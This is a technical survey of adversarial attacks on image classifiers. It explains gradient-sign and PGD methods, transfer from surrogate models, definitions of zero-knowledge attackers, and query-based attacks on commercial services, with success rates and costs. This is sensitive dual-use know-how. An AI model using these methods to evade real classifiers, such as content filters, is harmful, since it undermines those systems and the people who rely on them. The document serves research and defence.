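# Adversarial attacks with no access to the target model: transferability in the zero-knowledge setting

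## Adversarial examples and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and reported that an example made to fool one network often fools another, a property called transferability. Attackers can try to exploit transferability even when they can't look inside the target model or see any of its answers. In this zero-knowledge setting (unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography), they have to build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers.

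### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that assigns one of k labels to an input x. An image input is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network computes a score for every label, usually as probabilities that add up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

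Training measures the network's error with a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), which is about 0.1 when the correct label has a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each number that goes into the calculation changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters θ to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, to change the input and raise the loss. Computing either gradient requires θ, so an attacker who does not have the parameters cannot compute ∇ₓL.

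The attacker's problem is then to find an x' such that

‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y.

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value in the list, and ε is the perturbation budget, the maximum allowed for that change. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that produced it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the attack as a maximisation, in which the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. This is the practical version because the attacker can follow the slope of the loss, whereas a label jumps between values and has no slope to follow.

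### The gradient-sign method and PGD

The simplest way to raise the loss takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker uses only the sign of the slope for each pixel value, adding ε if raising the value increases the loss and subtracting ε if lowering it does. Every value with a non-zero slope therefore changes by the full budget.

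Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small steps can do so much damage. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the shift is about 3.9 for an image of 784 values and about 15.4 for one of 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average because its contributions cancel out. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the untargeted one-step method with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network.

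The one-step method treats the loss as a straight slope. Over longer distances it curves, so a better attack takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ), starting at or near x.

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used this scheme with steps of one brightness level, taking 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. They found that iterated attacks made finer changes to the image and fooled the classifier more often than the one-step method, except at very large budgets.

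Mądry and colleagues then tested whether a more thorough search would find stronger adversarial examples. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The evidence comes from small-image datasets and does not prove the conjecture, but it fits the general experience that a model is easy to fool when the attacker has its parameters.

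### How large is a small change?

Most digital images store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 brightness levels from 0 to 255. Papers state budgets in levels or on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below shows how far a mid-grey value of 128 may move.

| Budget in levels | ε on a 0–1 scale | Range open to a value of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.004 | 127 to 129 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 120 to 136 |
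| 16/255 | 0.06 | 112 to 144 |
| 25/255 | 0.1 | 103 to 153 |
| 77/255 | 0.3 | 51 to 205 |

Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at or below 16 levels because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. A budget of 0.1 is about one and a half times that limit, and 0.3 would spoil most photographs. These larger budgets are less extreme on MNIST, where the digits are close to pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can still read them without difficulty after changes of that size. A success rate at ε = 0.3 on digits is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would do at ε = 0.03 on photographs.

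Some papers instead report the root-mean-square change, a kind of average over the whole image. The largest change to a single value is at least as big as this average, so a root-mean-square change of 23 levels means that at least one value changed by 23 levels or more.

### Goals, surrogates and transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only when it gives one particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Both methods above need only a small alteration to become targeted: the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and steps against it, so that this label becomes more probable. ("Targeted" has a second use in the security literature. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reserve it for attacks on particular users or samples, and speak of error-specific and error-generic attacks for the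 distinction here.)

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters more when there are more labels. An untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand labels may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the two goals are the same when there are only two labels, as in a malware detector that sorts files into harmful and harmless.

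Two models take part in a transfer attack. The surrogate is the model that the attacker holds in full and uses to compute the change; the target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, gave transfer a formal definition. Let δₓ be the change computed for input x on surrogate f. Transfer from f to a target f' is then the number of inputs x in a representative set for which

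f'(x + δₓ) ≠ f'(x).

The untargeted success rate is the number of adversarial examples that transfer to f' divided by the number of inputs tried. The targeted success rate counts only the examples for which f' outputs the chosen label.

Untargeted examples can transfer far more often than targeted ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took five networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, and picked 100 images that all five classified correctly. They made examples on one network at a time and tried them on the other four. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks in 61% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on the surrogate every time, but on the other networks in only 0% to 4% of cases. The root-mean-square change was large in both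 experiments, at about 23 levels, and smaller changes transferred poorly even when the attack was untargeted. A claim that adversarial examples transfer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack's goal and the size of the change allowed.

### Early results

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter. They credit their own group's earlier work with the first demonstration of transfer between learning algorithms. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013, describes an attacker with limited knowledge who trains a surrogate model on similar data and attacks the surrogate. It recommends labeling that data with the target's outputs "when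 such feedback is available".

Early evidence that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They then made adversarial examples on one of the first two networks, the surrogate, using the smallest changes that would fool it (a root-mean-square size of about 0.06). These examples caused error rates of 26.2% on the other network trained on the first half and 5.9% on the network trained on the second half, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of similar size. When they scaled the same changes up to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The examples did transfer, but those that only just fooled the surrogate seldom fooled another network,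 so an attacker had to make larger changes than the surrogate required.

These experiments already varied the number and size of layers. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that transfer held across different architectures and separate training sets, and added that the models often made the same mistake. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a network of radial basis functions, which are units that respond only near a learned centre.

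In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues extended the comparison beyond neural networks, again using MNIST and untargeted attacks, most of them at budgets of 0.25 to 0.3. When models were trained on separate data, more than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models and at least 49% between deep networks. In the comparison across techniques, decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples they received, and deep networks between 0.82% and 38.27%. The examples made on decision trees had much smaller changes than the rest, which reduced the lower figures.

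### An attack that asks the target for labels

All these experimenters owned both models. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, published at a conference in 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used transfer to attack a model that someone else was running. They assumed the attacker had no large set of labelled images to train a surrogate, so they had the target label the data.

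The attacker starts with a small set of inputs of the right kind, submits them to the target, and trains a first surrogate on the labels that come back. For each input, the attacker then finds the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest and adds a new input a short way along it. The attacker sends the new inputs to the target for labelling and trains the surrogate again. Each round doubles the set and concentrates it where the target's labels are likely to change, so the surrogate's boundaries between labels end up in roughly the same places as the target's. Once the surrogate is good enough, the attacker uses the gradient-sign method on it to make adversarial examples.

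The researchers tried this on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which trained it automatically on data they uploaded and didn't show them its architecture or parameters. They started with 150 MNIST images and, after six rounds, had a surrogate whose untargeted examples fooled the target 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3. When they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%. This second surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with almost 95% for the target, which suggests that a surrogate can be useful to an attacker even if it is a mediocre classifier. A version of the method that used queries more efficiently needed 800 of them to train logistic regression surrogates for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The hosted classifiers then misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively.

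The attack depends on queries to the target, although the paper describes its attacker as having no knowledge of the model. That description is correct only for the architecture, parameters and training data. With the trackpad digits, the surrogate's training set grew to 6,400 inputs, all labeled by the target. An attacker who cannot obtain those labels cannot train this surrogate, so the attack falls outside the zero-knowledge setting, and its success rates do not show what is possible there.

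### The ladder of access

Attackers can have different levels of access to the target model. The middle levels below follow the definitions in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

- With white-box access the attacker holds the parameters and the architecture, and can compute the gradient exactly.
- With query access to all scores, the attacker submits inputs and reads off a probability for every label. The gradient is out of sight, but the attacker can estimate it from the way the scores shift between similar inputs.
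- With query access to some scores, the attacker sees figures only for the few highest-ranking labels. The Google Cloud Vision service worked like this in 2018.
- With labels only, the attacker learns what the model decided and not how close the decision was. Papernot's substitute attack needs no more than this.
- At the bottom the attacker gets nothing back at all. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the term "one-shot" for a transfer attack without feedback.

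The names for these levels of access vary from paper to paper, and Biggio and Roli apply "zero-knowledge" to attackers who do send queries. At every level but the last, an attacker can use a failed attempt to adjust the next one. At the last level, the attacker has to finish the example before it reaches the target and get the surrogate from a source other than the target.

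## What a zero-knowledge attacker still knows

Researchers use "zero-knowledge" for attackers who know very different things, including some who know enough to attack without transfer. Success rates reported under that term may therefore describe different problems. Even an attacker with no access to the target model still knows a good deal, and most published transfer attacks depend on that knowledge.

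### Rival definitions

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge using four items: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Their "zero-knowledge" attacker has no exact copy of any of these, but can query the model and see the labels or scores it returns. An attacker who sends no queries and trains a surrogate image classifier on similar photographs fits their "limited-knowledge" class better, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels.

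In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who has the whole classifier and computes adversarial examples on it directly, but doesn't know that it is protected by a detector, an extra check that tries to spot and reject adversarial inputs. They treated this attack as an easy first test that any detector should pass, yet six of the ten detectors they studied did significantly worse on it than earlier work had suggested. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), calls an attacker with this knowledge "grey-box".

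Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "no-box" in *ZOO* for the case that their own query-based attack did not cover. Their no-box attacker has ordinary labelled images but knows nothing about the target network and cannot query it, so only transfer attacks are possible. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) uses "black box without probing" for nearly the same situation, although its attacker may have limited knowledge of the model.

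Later papers kept the ban on queries but changed the other conditions. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker reference data and a family of models that contains the target. The family may include every DenseNet, a common type of image network, which the paper counts as almost no knowledge. It can also contain only the target, in which case the attacker knows the model completely but sends it no queries.

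Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, assume an attacker who has no access to the target's training data or to models trained on it, and who can collect only some tens of images from the same domain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, likewise allow only a few samples, which the target must be very likely to classify correctly. They keep the number small because an attacker with as many samples as the target's owner could train a similar model, so banning the original training data would make little difference.

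### The definition used here

In this report, a zero-knowledge attacker has no access to the target's parameters, architecture or outputs, but may have any amount of data, other models and computing power. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the attacker had.

Write the finished adversarial example as

x' = A(x, y, S),

where A is the attacker's whole procedure, x and y are the original input and its correct label, and S is everything else the attacker holds. The attack meets the definition if nothing in S came from the target's parameters, architecture or outputs. A simple check is to imagine that the owner had always used a different model for the same task, with another architecture and other parameters. In a zero-knowledge attack, x' would be exactly the same. If the attacker had read even one of the target's labels, x' might be different, because the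 other model might have returned a different label.

| Source | Name for the setting | What the attacker has of the target | Other resources | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Zero-knowledge | Labels or scores in reply to queries | Similar data | No |
| Carlini and Wagner | Zero-knowledge | The whole classifier, but not its detector | Not restricted | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No-box | Nothing | Labelled images | Yes |
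| *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* | Black box without probing | No outputs, and little or no other knowledge | Not specified | If the architecture is unknown |
| Bose and colleagues | No-box | A family of models that contains it | Reference data | If the family is too broad to reveal the architecture |
| Li and colleagues | No-box | Nothing | Some tens of images | Yes, with stricter limits on data |
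| Sun and colleagues | No-box | No outputs | A few samples it probably classifies correctly | Yes, with stricter limits on data |

### What remains when the model is unknown

An attacker who meets this definition may still know or have the following:

- The task. As Biggio and Roli point out, an attacker knows what a classifier is for, just as any other user does. This also gives away the general kind of training data, since a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.
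- The kind of input, and which changes to it could matter. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs changes the file but cannot affect this detector, so an attacker who doesn't know how the detector works may waste the whole effort.
- The route by which inputs reach the model. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, while someone who places an object in front of a camera has much less control.
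- Perhaps the set of labels. This matters most in a targeted attack, where the attacker must choose a label that the target can actually output.
- Data from the same field, which may be anything from a handful of pictures to a large public collection.
- Public pretrained models, which other people have already trained and released. These are plentiful for images and may be scarce in other fields, especially where security matters.

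The last two items vary most between experiments. The zero-knowledge setting can include both an attacker with ten photographs and one with the target's entire training set, and there is no reason to expect them to do equally well.

### Four questions about an attacker

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four questions, which can help distinguish such cases. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research.

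1. Can the attacker query the target before sending the final adversarial input?
2. If so, does the target return only a label, some of its scores or all of them?
3. How far does the attacker's data overlap with the target's training data: not at all, partly or completely?
4. Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

The third question is whether the attacker's samples come from the same sources as the target's training data. The overlap can be in the images, the labels or both. It counts as complete if the attacker has the target's own training set, or different images from the same source with the same labels. The fourth question, about the surrogate's accuracy, has no fixed threshold. Suya and colleagues suggest that one could require it to be within a chosen percentage of the target's accuracy.

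A zero-knowledge attacker cannot query the target, so the second question does not apply. The answers to the other two give six combinations, ranging from too little data with no overlap to plenty of data with complete overlap.

Pretrained models complicate this scheme because an attacker who downloads a network trained on the target's training set benefits from those images without having any of them. Suya and colleagues therefore record such an attacker as having no data of their own, but rate data quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. One download can thus move an attacker from no overlap with the target's training data to complete overlap. Many published attacks use such a model, including most of those that only change how the attacker computes gradients on a standard surrogate.

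Suya and colleagues found no published attack for two of the six combinations, those with plenty of data but only partial overlap or none. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An attacker can often collect many roughly similar images from the internet, but can seldom get data from the source of a company's private training set. The most studied combination had complete overlap, usually through a pretrained model. They knew of only one attack that used neither overlapping data nor a pretrained model. Most of the evidence up to 2023 therefore concerns attackers with unusually good data or good surrogates.

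### Putting knowledge in order

If one attacker has better data and another knows the target's architecture, it is not obvious which knows more. In *SoK*, another survey, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) worked out when such comparisons are possible. They represent each piece of knowledge as an information extraction oracle, an imaginary device that gives the attacker one kind of information on request. For an input x, a score oracle returns the target's scores, M(x), while a label oracle returns only the resulting label. An oracle can also track information such as the number of queries the attacker has left.

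In the simplest case, oracle O₁ dominates oracle O₂ if an attacker can efficiently compute the second one's answers from the first one's. In symbols, there is an efficient function g such that

g(O₁(x)) = O₂(x) for every input x.

Parameters dominate scores, and scores dominate labels, because an attacker can calculate the scores from the parameters and read the label off the scores. An exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures that includes it. Labels and architecture can't be ranked against each other because neither gives the attacker the other, so the ordering is only partial. An attacker with both has a combined oracle that returns both the label and the architecture.

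Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw up a separate ordering for each of four categories:

- Model information covers the parameters, architecture, scores and labels.
- Data information may be the target's training set, other samples from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere.
- Training information ranges from a single fact, such as the loss function, to the complete training procedure.
- Defence information ranges from a list of possible defences to the exact defence and its settings.

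The zero-knowledge definition rules out most of the first category and doesn't restrict the others. A list of possible architectures is hard to classify, because a list of every plausible design gives the attacker no information, but a short list can come close to identifying the target's architecture. Bose and colleagues' family of models raises the same difficulty.

### Can other knowledge make up for not knowing the model?

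Fenaux and Kerschbaum then used these categories to compare published attacks. They gathered 83 papers, narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance, and used the reported success rates without rerunning the attacks. They covered untargeted attacks that make small changes to images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The table gives the average share of altered images that undefended targets misclassified.

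| What the attacker had | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | Over 95% | 99.96% |
| Query access to scores | 98.5% | 100% |
| Query access to labels | 99.49% | no result |
| No outputs, but the training data, training information and a list of possible architectures | 72.4% to 93.48% | 92.62% |
| No outputs, but the architecture, data from the same distribution and training information | no result | 87.0% |
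| No outputs, but unrelated data, training information and a list of possible architectures | no result | 47.19% |

Bose and colleagues' method, the best transfer attack on CIFAR-10, came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer may be easier than people thought, because knowing the training data and training process can largely make up for not knowing the model. They think the data matter most, since the one CIFAR-10 attack without related data did far worse than the others.

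The direction of this finding is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The three ImageNet attacks in the fourth row had the same knowledge, yet their success rates differ by 21 points, about three times the gap between transfer and white-box access on CIFAR-10. One attack had a budget of 10/256, one had a budget that its paper did not state, and one could change up to 1,024 pixels by any amount. Fenaux and Kerschbaum excluded a fourth transfer attack, which had a budget of 8/256 and a success rate of only 19.14% on the one network it had a result for. The method, the budget and the choice of targets can matter as much as what the attacker knows.

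The evidence about unrelated data is weaker still. The 47.19% comes from a different attack on one custom-built network, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from the data rather than from the attack or the target. Fenaux and Kerschbaum themselves call the figure unreliable.

These rates also include images that the targets would have misclassified without any attack. On ImageNet, such images made up about a quarter of the total. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore suggest a second measure,

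(error rate under attack)² − (error rate on unaltered images)².

For one CIFAR-10 target, the error rate rose from 13.1% to 97.3%, which gives 0.973² − 0.131² = 0.930. Several papers did not report their targets' error rates on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum took each missing figure from another paper.

The results for defended models show how much the choice of target can distort the comparison. On CIFAR-10, Bose and colleagues' transfer attack scored 0.167 on this measure, slightly more than the best white-box attack at 0.163. A white-box attacker can copy any transfer attack, so knowing more about the target cannot have made the attack weaker. The scores differ because the attacks were tested on different targets. One of the five models in the transfer experiment used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists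 them. On that model, the transfer attack raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%, a score of 0.030.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison therefore supports a narrower claim, that an attacker can often fool an undefended image classifier without seeing its outputs if they have its training data and know how it was trained. The comparison gives little reason to expect the same from an attacker who has to guess both.

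### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Most of the transfer attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum studied used the target's training procedure to build the surrogate, but the papers describing these attacks did not list the procedure as something the attacker knew. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that black-box attacks implicitly rely on the target's training set, its outputs or both.

An experiment that treats the model as unknown may still assume any of the following:

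- The surrogate and the target learned from the same dataset and have the same labels.
- Both training sets contain the labels in the same proportions.
- The attacker can reproduce the target's training procedure.
- The target's architecture belongs to the family from which the attacker picked a surrogate.
- The target has no defence, and no detector checks its inputs.
- The altered pixel values reach the model unchanged.
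- The attacker knows which settings will work best on the target.

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tests some of these assumptions separately. DUMB refers to the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance between classes. Each can match between surrogate and target or not, which gives eight cases, from all three matching (best for the attacker) to none matching (worst). A real zero-knowledge attacker would not know which case applied, but a researcher who sets up both models does and can report results for each case.

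### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker picks a popular public network as the surrogate, and the target happens to be built on the same backbone, the main body of the network. The attack still meets the definition, because the attacker did not know about the match and would have made the same examples for any other target. However, the success rate comes from a chance match and may overstate how well the attack would work on a target with a different backbone. Suya and colleagues note that knowing the target's structure, or even its family, can improve success, especially when the data overlap strongly. If the attacker chose the surrogate after reading about the target's design, the attack used knowledge of the architecture and falls outside the definition.

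A less visible problem arises when researchers try several step sizes or step counts on the target models and report the best result. The attack sends no queries in the final test, but the researchers have already used the targets' outputs to choose its settings. In one of Suya and colleagues' experiments, for example, success against an adversarially trained target peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the surrogate kept rising, so an attacker watching only the surrogate would not have known when to stop. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on one group of models and measuring success on another.

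An attacker who shares the target's public training dataset still meets the definition, which doesn't cover training data, but is much better informed. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) questions whether an attacker who knows nothing about a model would realistically have the same labels and even the exact training set. This could happen if the owner disclosed using a public dataset, but then the attacker would know something about the model. Li and colleagues treat a surrogate that shares the targets' 1.2 million training images as an outside comparison, not as a no-box attack. Attacks can succeed much less often without this overlap, so results with a shared dataset are poor evidence about attackers who have to collect their own data.

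Finally, an attacker who submits one trial example before the real one and learns how the target responded has query access. Suya and colleagues count any query before the final input as such access, and in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's terms the attacker has a label oracle with a single query. Even one answer can help. Suppose an attacker has two adversarial examples, each with an independent 50% chance of fooling the target, and the target always gives the same answer to the same input. Submitting either one without a trial succeeds half the time. If the attacker tries the first and switches to the second only when the first fails, the final submission succeeds 75% of the time.

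An attacker who sends both examples without reading any reply is still in the zero-knowledge setting. Each example has a 50% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is again 75%. A published success rate therefore needs to be labelled as per example or per batch.

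## Three restricted forms of query access

An attacker who can query the target model does not have to rely on transfer, because the model's outputs show whether a change to the input is working. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues studied how well such an attacker does when a service limits the number of queries or the detail of its outputs. They defined three settings, each based on a commercial service. The attacker uses the target's outputs in all three, so none is zero-knowledge, but they are the closest settings to it in which the attacker still gets feedback. The number of queries an attack needs rises steeply as the outputs become less detailed.

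### The settings and the services behind them

Ilyas and colleagues start from query access to all scores, with no limit on the number of queries. Each setting takes something away.

- In the query-limited setting, the attacker still sees every probability but can send only so many queries, because of either time or money. The example is a service from the company Clarifai that gave the probability that an image was "not safe for work" (NSFW). After the first 2,500 predictions, it charged at least $2.40 per 1,000.
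- In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the k highest-ranking labels. Google Cloud Vision returned a list whose length varied from image to image, with confidence scores that did not add up to 1.
- In the label-only setting, the attacker sees up to k labels in order of rank, with no scores. Google Photos, for instance, tagged the pictures that users uploaded without showing how confident it was in each tag.

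The query-limited setting restricts how often the attacker can query the model, while the other two restrict what the attacker can see. A real service may impose both kinds of restriction. Ilyas and colleagues tested the partial-information and label-only settings in the hardest case, k = 1, where the attacker sees only the top label, with its score in the first setting and without it in the second.

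All their attacks were targeted, and in the ImageNet experiments the researchers picked the wrong label at random for each image.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can still use PGD, but has to estimate each gradient from queries.

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from queries is to test one value at a time, raising it a little in one query and lowering it a little in the next. Inception v3, the ImageNet network in these experiments, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in all. A single gradient would therefore take 536,406 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Chen and colleagues' *ZOO* attack reduced the number of queries by working on a few values at a time, but Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier with earlier methods would take millions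 of queries.

Their own method changes all the values at once, using a technique called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The attacker draws a list u of random numbers, one for each value in the image, and submits two copies of the image, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small constant. If the first copy gets a higher probability for the chosen label, moving the image in the direction of u should help. If the second does, the opposite direction should. With n such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

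ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [ P(y'|x + σuᵢ) − P(y'|x − σuᵢ) ],

where y' is the chosen label. When σ is small, the difference in square brackets is close to 2σ times the slope of P in the direction uᵢ. Each pair therefore contributes its direction multiplied by the slope along it, and the average of these contributions approaches the true gradient as the number of pairs grows.

Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and used 50 queries for each estimate. These queries cover only 25 random directions, so they give a rough estimate of a gradient with 268,203 components. After each estimate, the attacker takes an ordinary PGD step, using ĝ in place of the true gradient. A rough estimate is enough because PGD only needs steps that tend to go uphill. The attack also uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so that random errors partly cancel. At 50 queries a step, an attack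 that uses 11,550 queries takes 231 steps.

### Working backwards from the wrong image

This method fails if the service doesn't return a score for the chosen label. For example, an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers to be labelled "dog" might get scores only for "skiing", "snow" and "winter". If a small change to the picture raises the model's score for "dog" slightly, the attacker can't tell, because "dog" is still missing from the list.

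For the partial-information setting, Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from the other end, with a picture of a dog. The service already labels it "dog" and gives a score, but it looks nothing like the skiers. The attack alternates between two operations:

1. It moves the picture closer to the original photograph by reducing the largest difference allowed between them, while keeping "dog" on the list.
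2. It uses NES to raise the score for "dog" within the new limit, which makes room for the next reduction.

The picture gradually comes to look like the skiers, but the service still labels it "dog". If a step would remove "dog" from the list, the attack tries a smaller step. If that fails, it backs up and reduces the limit more slowly.

In the experiments, the limit started at 0.5 and fell by at most 0.001 at a time, so it took at least 450 reductions to reach 0.05. With 50 queries for each gradient estimate, that comes to about 22,500 queries even if nothing goes wrong.

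### Using noise in place of a score

In the label-only setting, the attacker can still start from a picture of a dog, but the model returns no score for the attacker to raise. The label alone doesn't show whether the picture is close to being labeled something else. Ilyas and colleagues estimate this by making many copies of the picture, each with a little random noise, and checking how often the model still labels them "dog". If 49 of 50 copies keep the label, the picture is probably well inside the region that the model labels "dog". If only 26 do, the picture is probably near the edge.

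More precisely, they define

R(x) = k − rank(y'|x),

which is larger when the chosen label is higher on the list, and use the average of R over random noise,

S(x) = E[ R(x + δ) ], with every value of δ drawn evenly from −μ to μ.

When the attacker sees only one label, raising S means raising the share of noisy copies that keep the chosen label. The attacker estimates S from a sample and uses it in place of the score in the partial-information attack.

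Each estimate of S took 50 queries, and each gradient estimate used S at 50 points, so a single step took 2,500 queries instead of 50. This explains most of the difference in query counts between the two settings. Fifty times the median for the partial-information attack is about 2.5 million queries, close to the label-only attack's median of 2.7 million.

### Results and prices

The table shows the targeted results on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, a change of up to about 13 brightness levels. The cost column applies Clarifai's 2018 price to the median number of queries, with the first 2,500 free. The query-limited attack, for example, costs (11,550 − 2,500) × $2.40 / 1,000, or about $22. The last column assumes the service answers ten queries a second.

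| Setting | What the attacker saw | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 19 minutes |
| Partial-information | Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 83 minutes |
| Label-only | Top label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,474 | 75 hours |

Hiding the scores did little to prevent the attacks in these tests, but it made them require nearly 300 times as many queries. The label-only success rate is less certain than the other two because it comes from only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction.

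Ilyas and colleagues measured these success rates by letting each attack run until it succeeded or reached a very high limit, such as a million queries in the query-limited setting. A service that cut the attacker off after 11,550 queries would have stopped about half of the query-limited attacks. Given enough queries, though, targeted attacks that use feedback are much more reliable than those that rely on transfer. Ilyas and colleagues contrast their results with Liu and colleagues' zero-query attack on Clarifai, in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred.

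They also used the partial-information method on Google Cloud Vision, without knowing its full list of labels or how many it would return. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service also returned "snow" and "winter", but not "skiing". This is a single image at ε = 0.1, twice the budget in the ImageNet experiments, so it shows that the method can work on a commercial system but not how often it does.

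### How far the number of queries has fallen

Later attacks need far fewer queries, especially when the attacker sees all the scores and will accept any wrong label. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a method that uses no gradients. It picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts the colours in it as far as the budget allows and keeps the change only if the scores move towards the attacker's goal. On Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, untargeted attacks succeeded on 99.7% of images and needed an average of 197 queries, with a median of 24. An earlier method, Bandits, needed an average of 957 and a median of 218.

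*Square Attack* needed a median of one query on VGG-16-BN, another ImageNet network. The attack starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image, and for at least half of the images the stripes were enough to fool the network. An attacker can add stripes without any answer from the target, so much of the attack's success on this network did not depend on query access.

Some of the remaining queries in untargeted attacks may be unnecessary. When an attack lowers the probability of the correct label, that probability spreads over the other labels, and the attack can drift from one wrong label towards another without reaching any of them. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) proposes running the attack untargeted briefly, then targeting whichever wrong label is most probable at that point. In 4,500 runs with three attack methods on five ImageNet classifiers, this was nearly as efficient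 as knowing the best label from the start.

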